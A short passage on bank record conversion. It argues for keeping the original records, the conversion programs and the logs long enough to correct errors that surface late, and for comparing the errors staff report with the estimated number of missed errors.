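Because some errors surface so late, accepting that some remain is much safer if the bank can still correct them. To do that, it needs the old records, the conversion programs and the log. How long the bank keeps these should depend on how long errors take to appear, within the limits of privacy law. Software gives some idea of the delay. In the 20 projects that Paina and colleagues studied, maintainers fixed 2,457 bugs from one starting version within 18 months. From the rate of fixes, Paina and colleagues estimate that the total will reach 5,200 to 5,900 within five years, which would mean that more than half of those bugs were still unfixed after 18 months. Errors in bank records may surface faster or more slowly, but finding few in the first year is not a good enough reason to delete the originals after 12 months.

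The bank also needs to track the errors staff find. It can give them a simple way to report suspicious records, and should compare the number of confirmed reports with its estimate of missed errors. If staff find 100 notes with a changed meaning when the bank expected 60 in total, the estimate was too low and the bank should reconsider its decision to accept the remainder. A single error of a new kind can be a more serious warning, because the planted errors included nothing like it.
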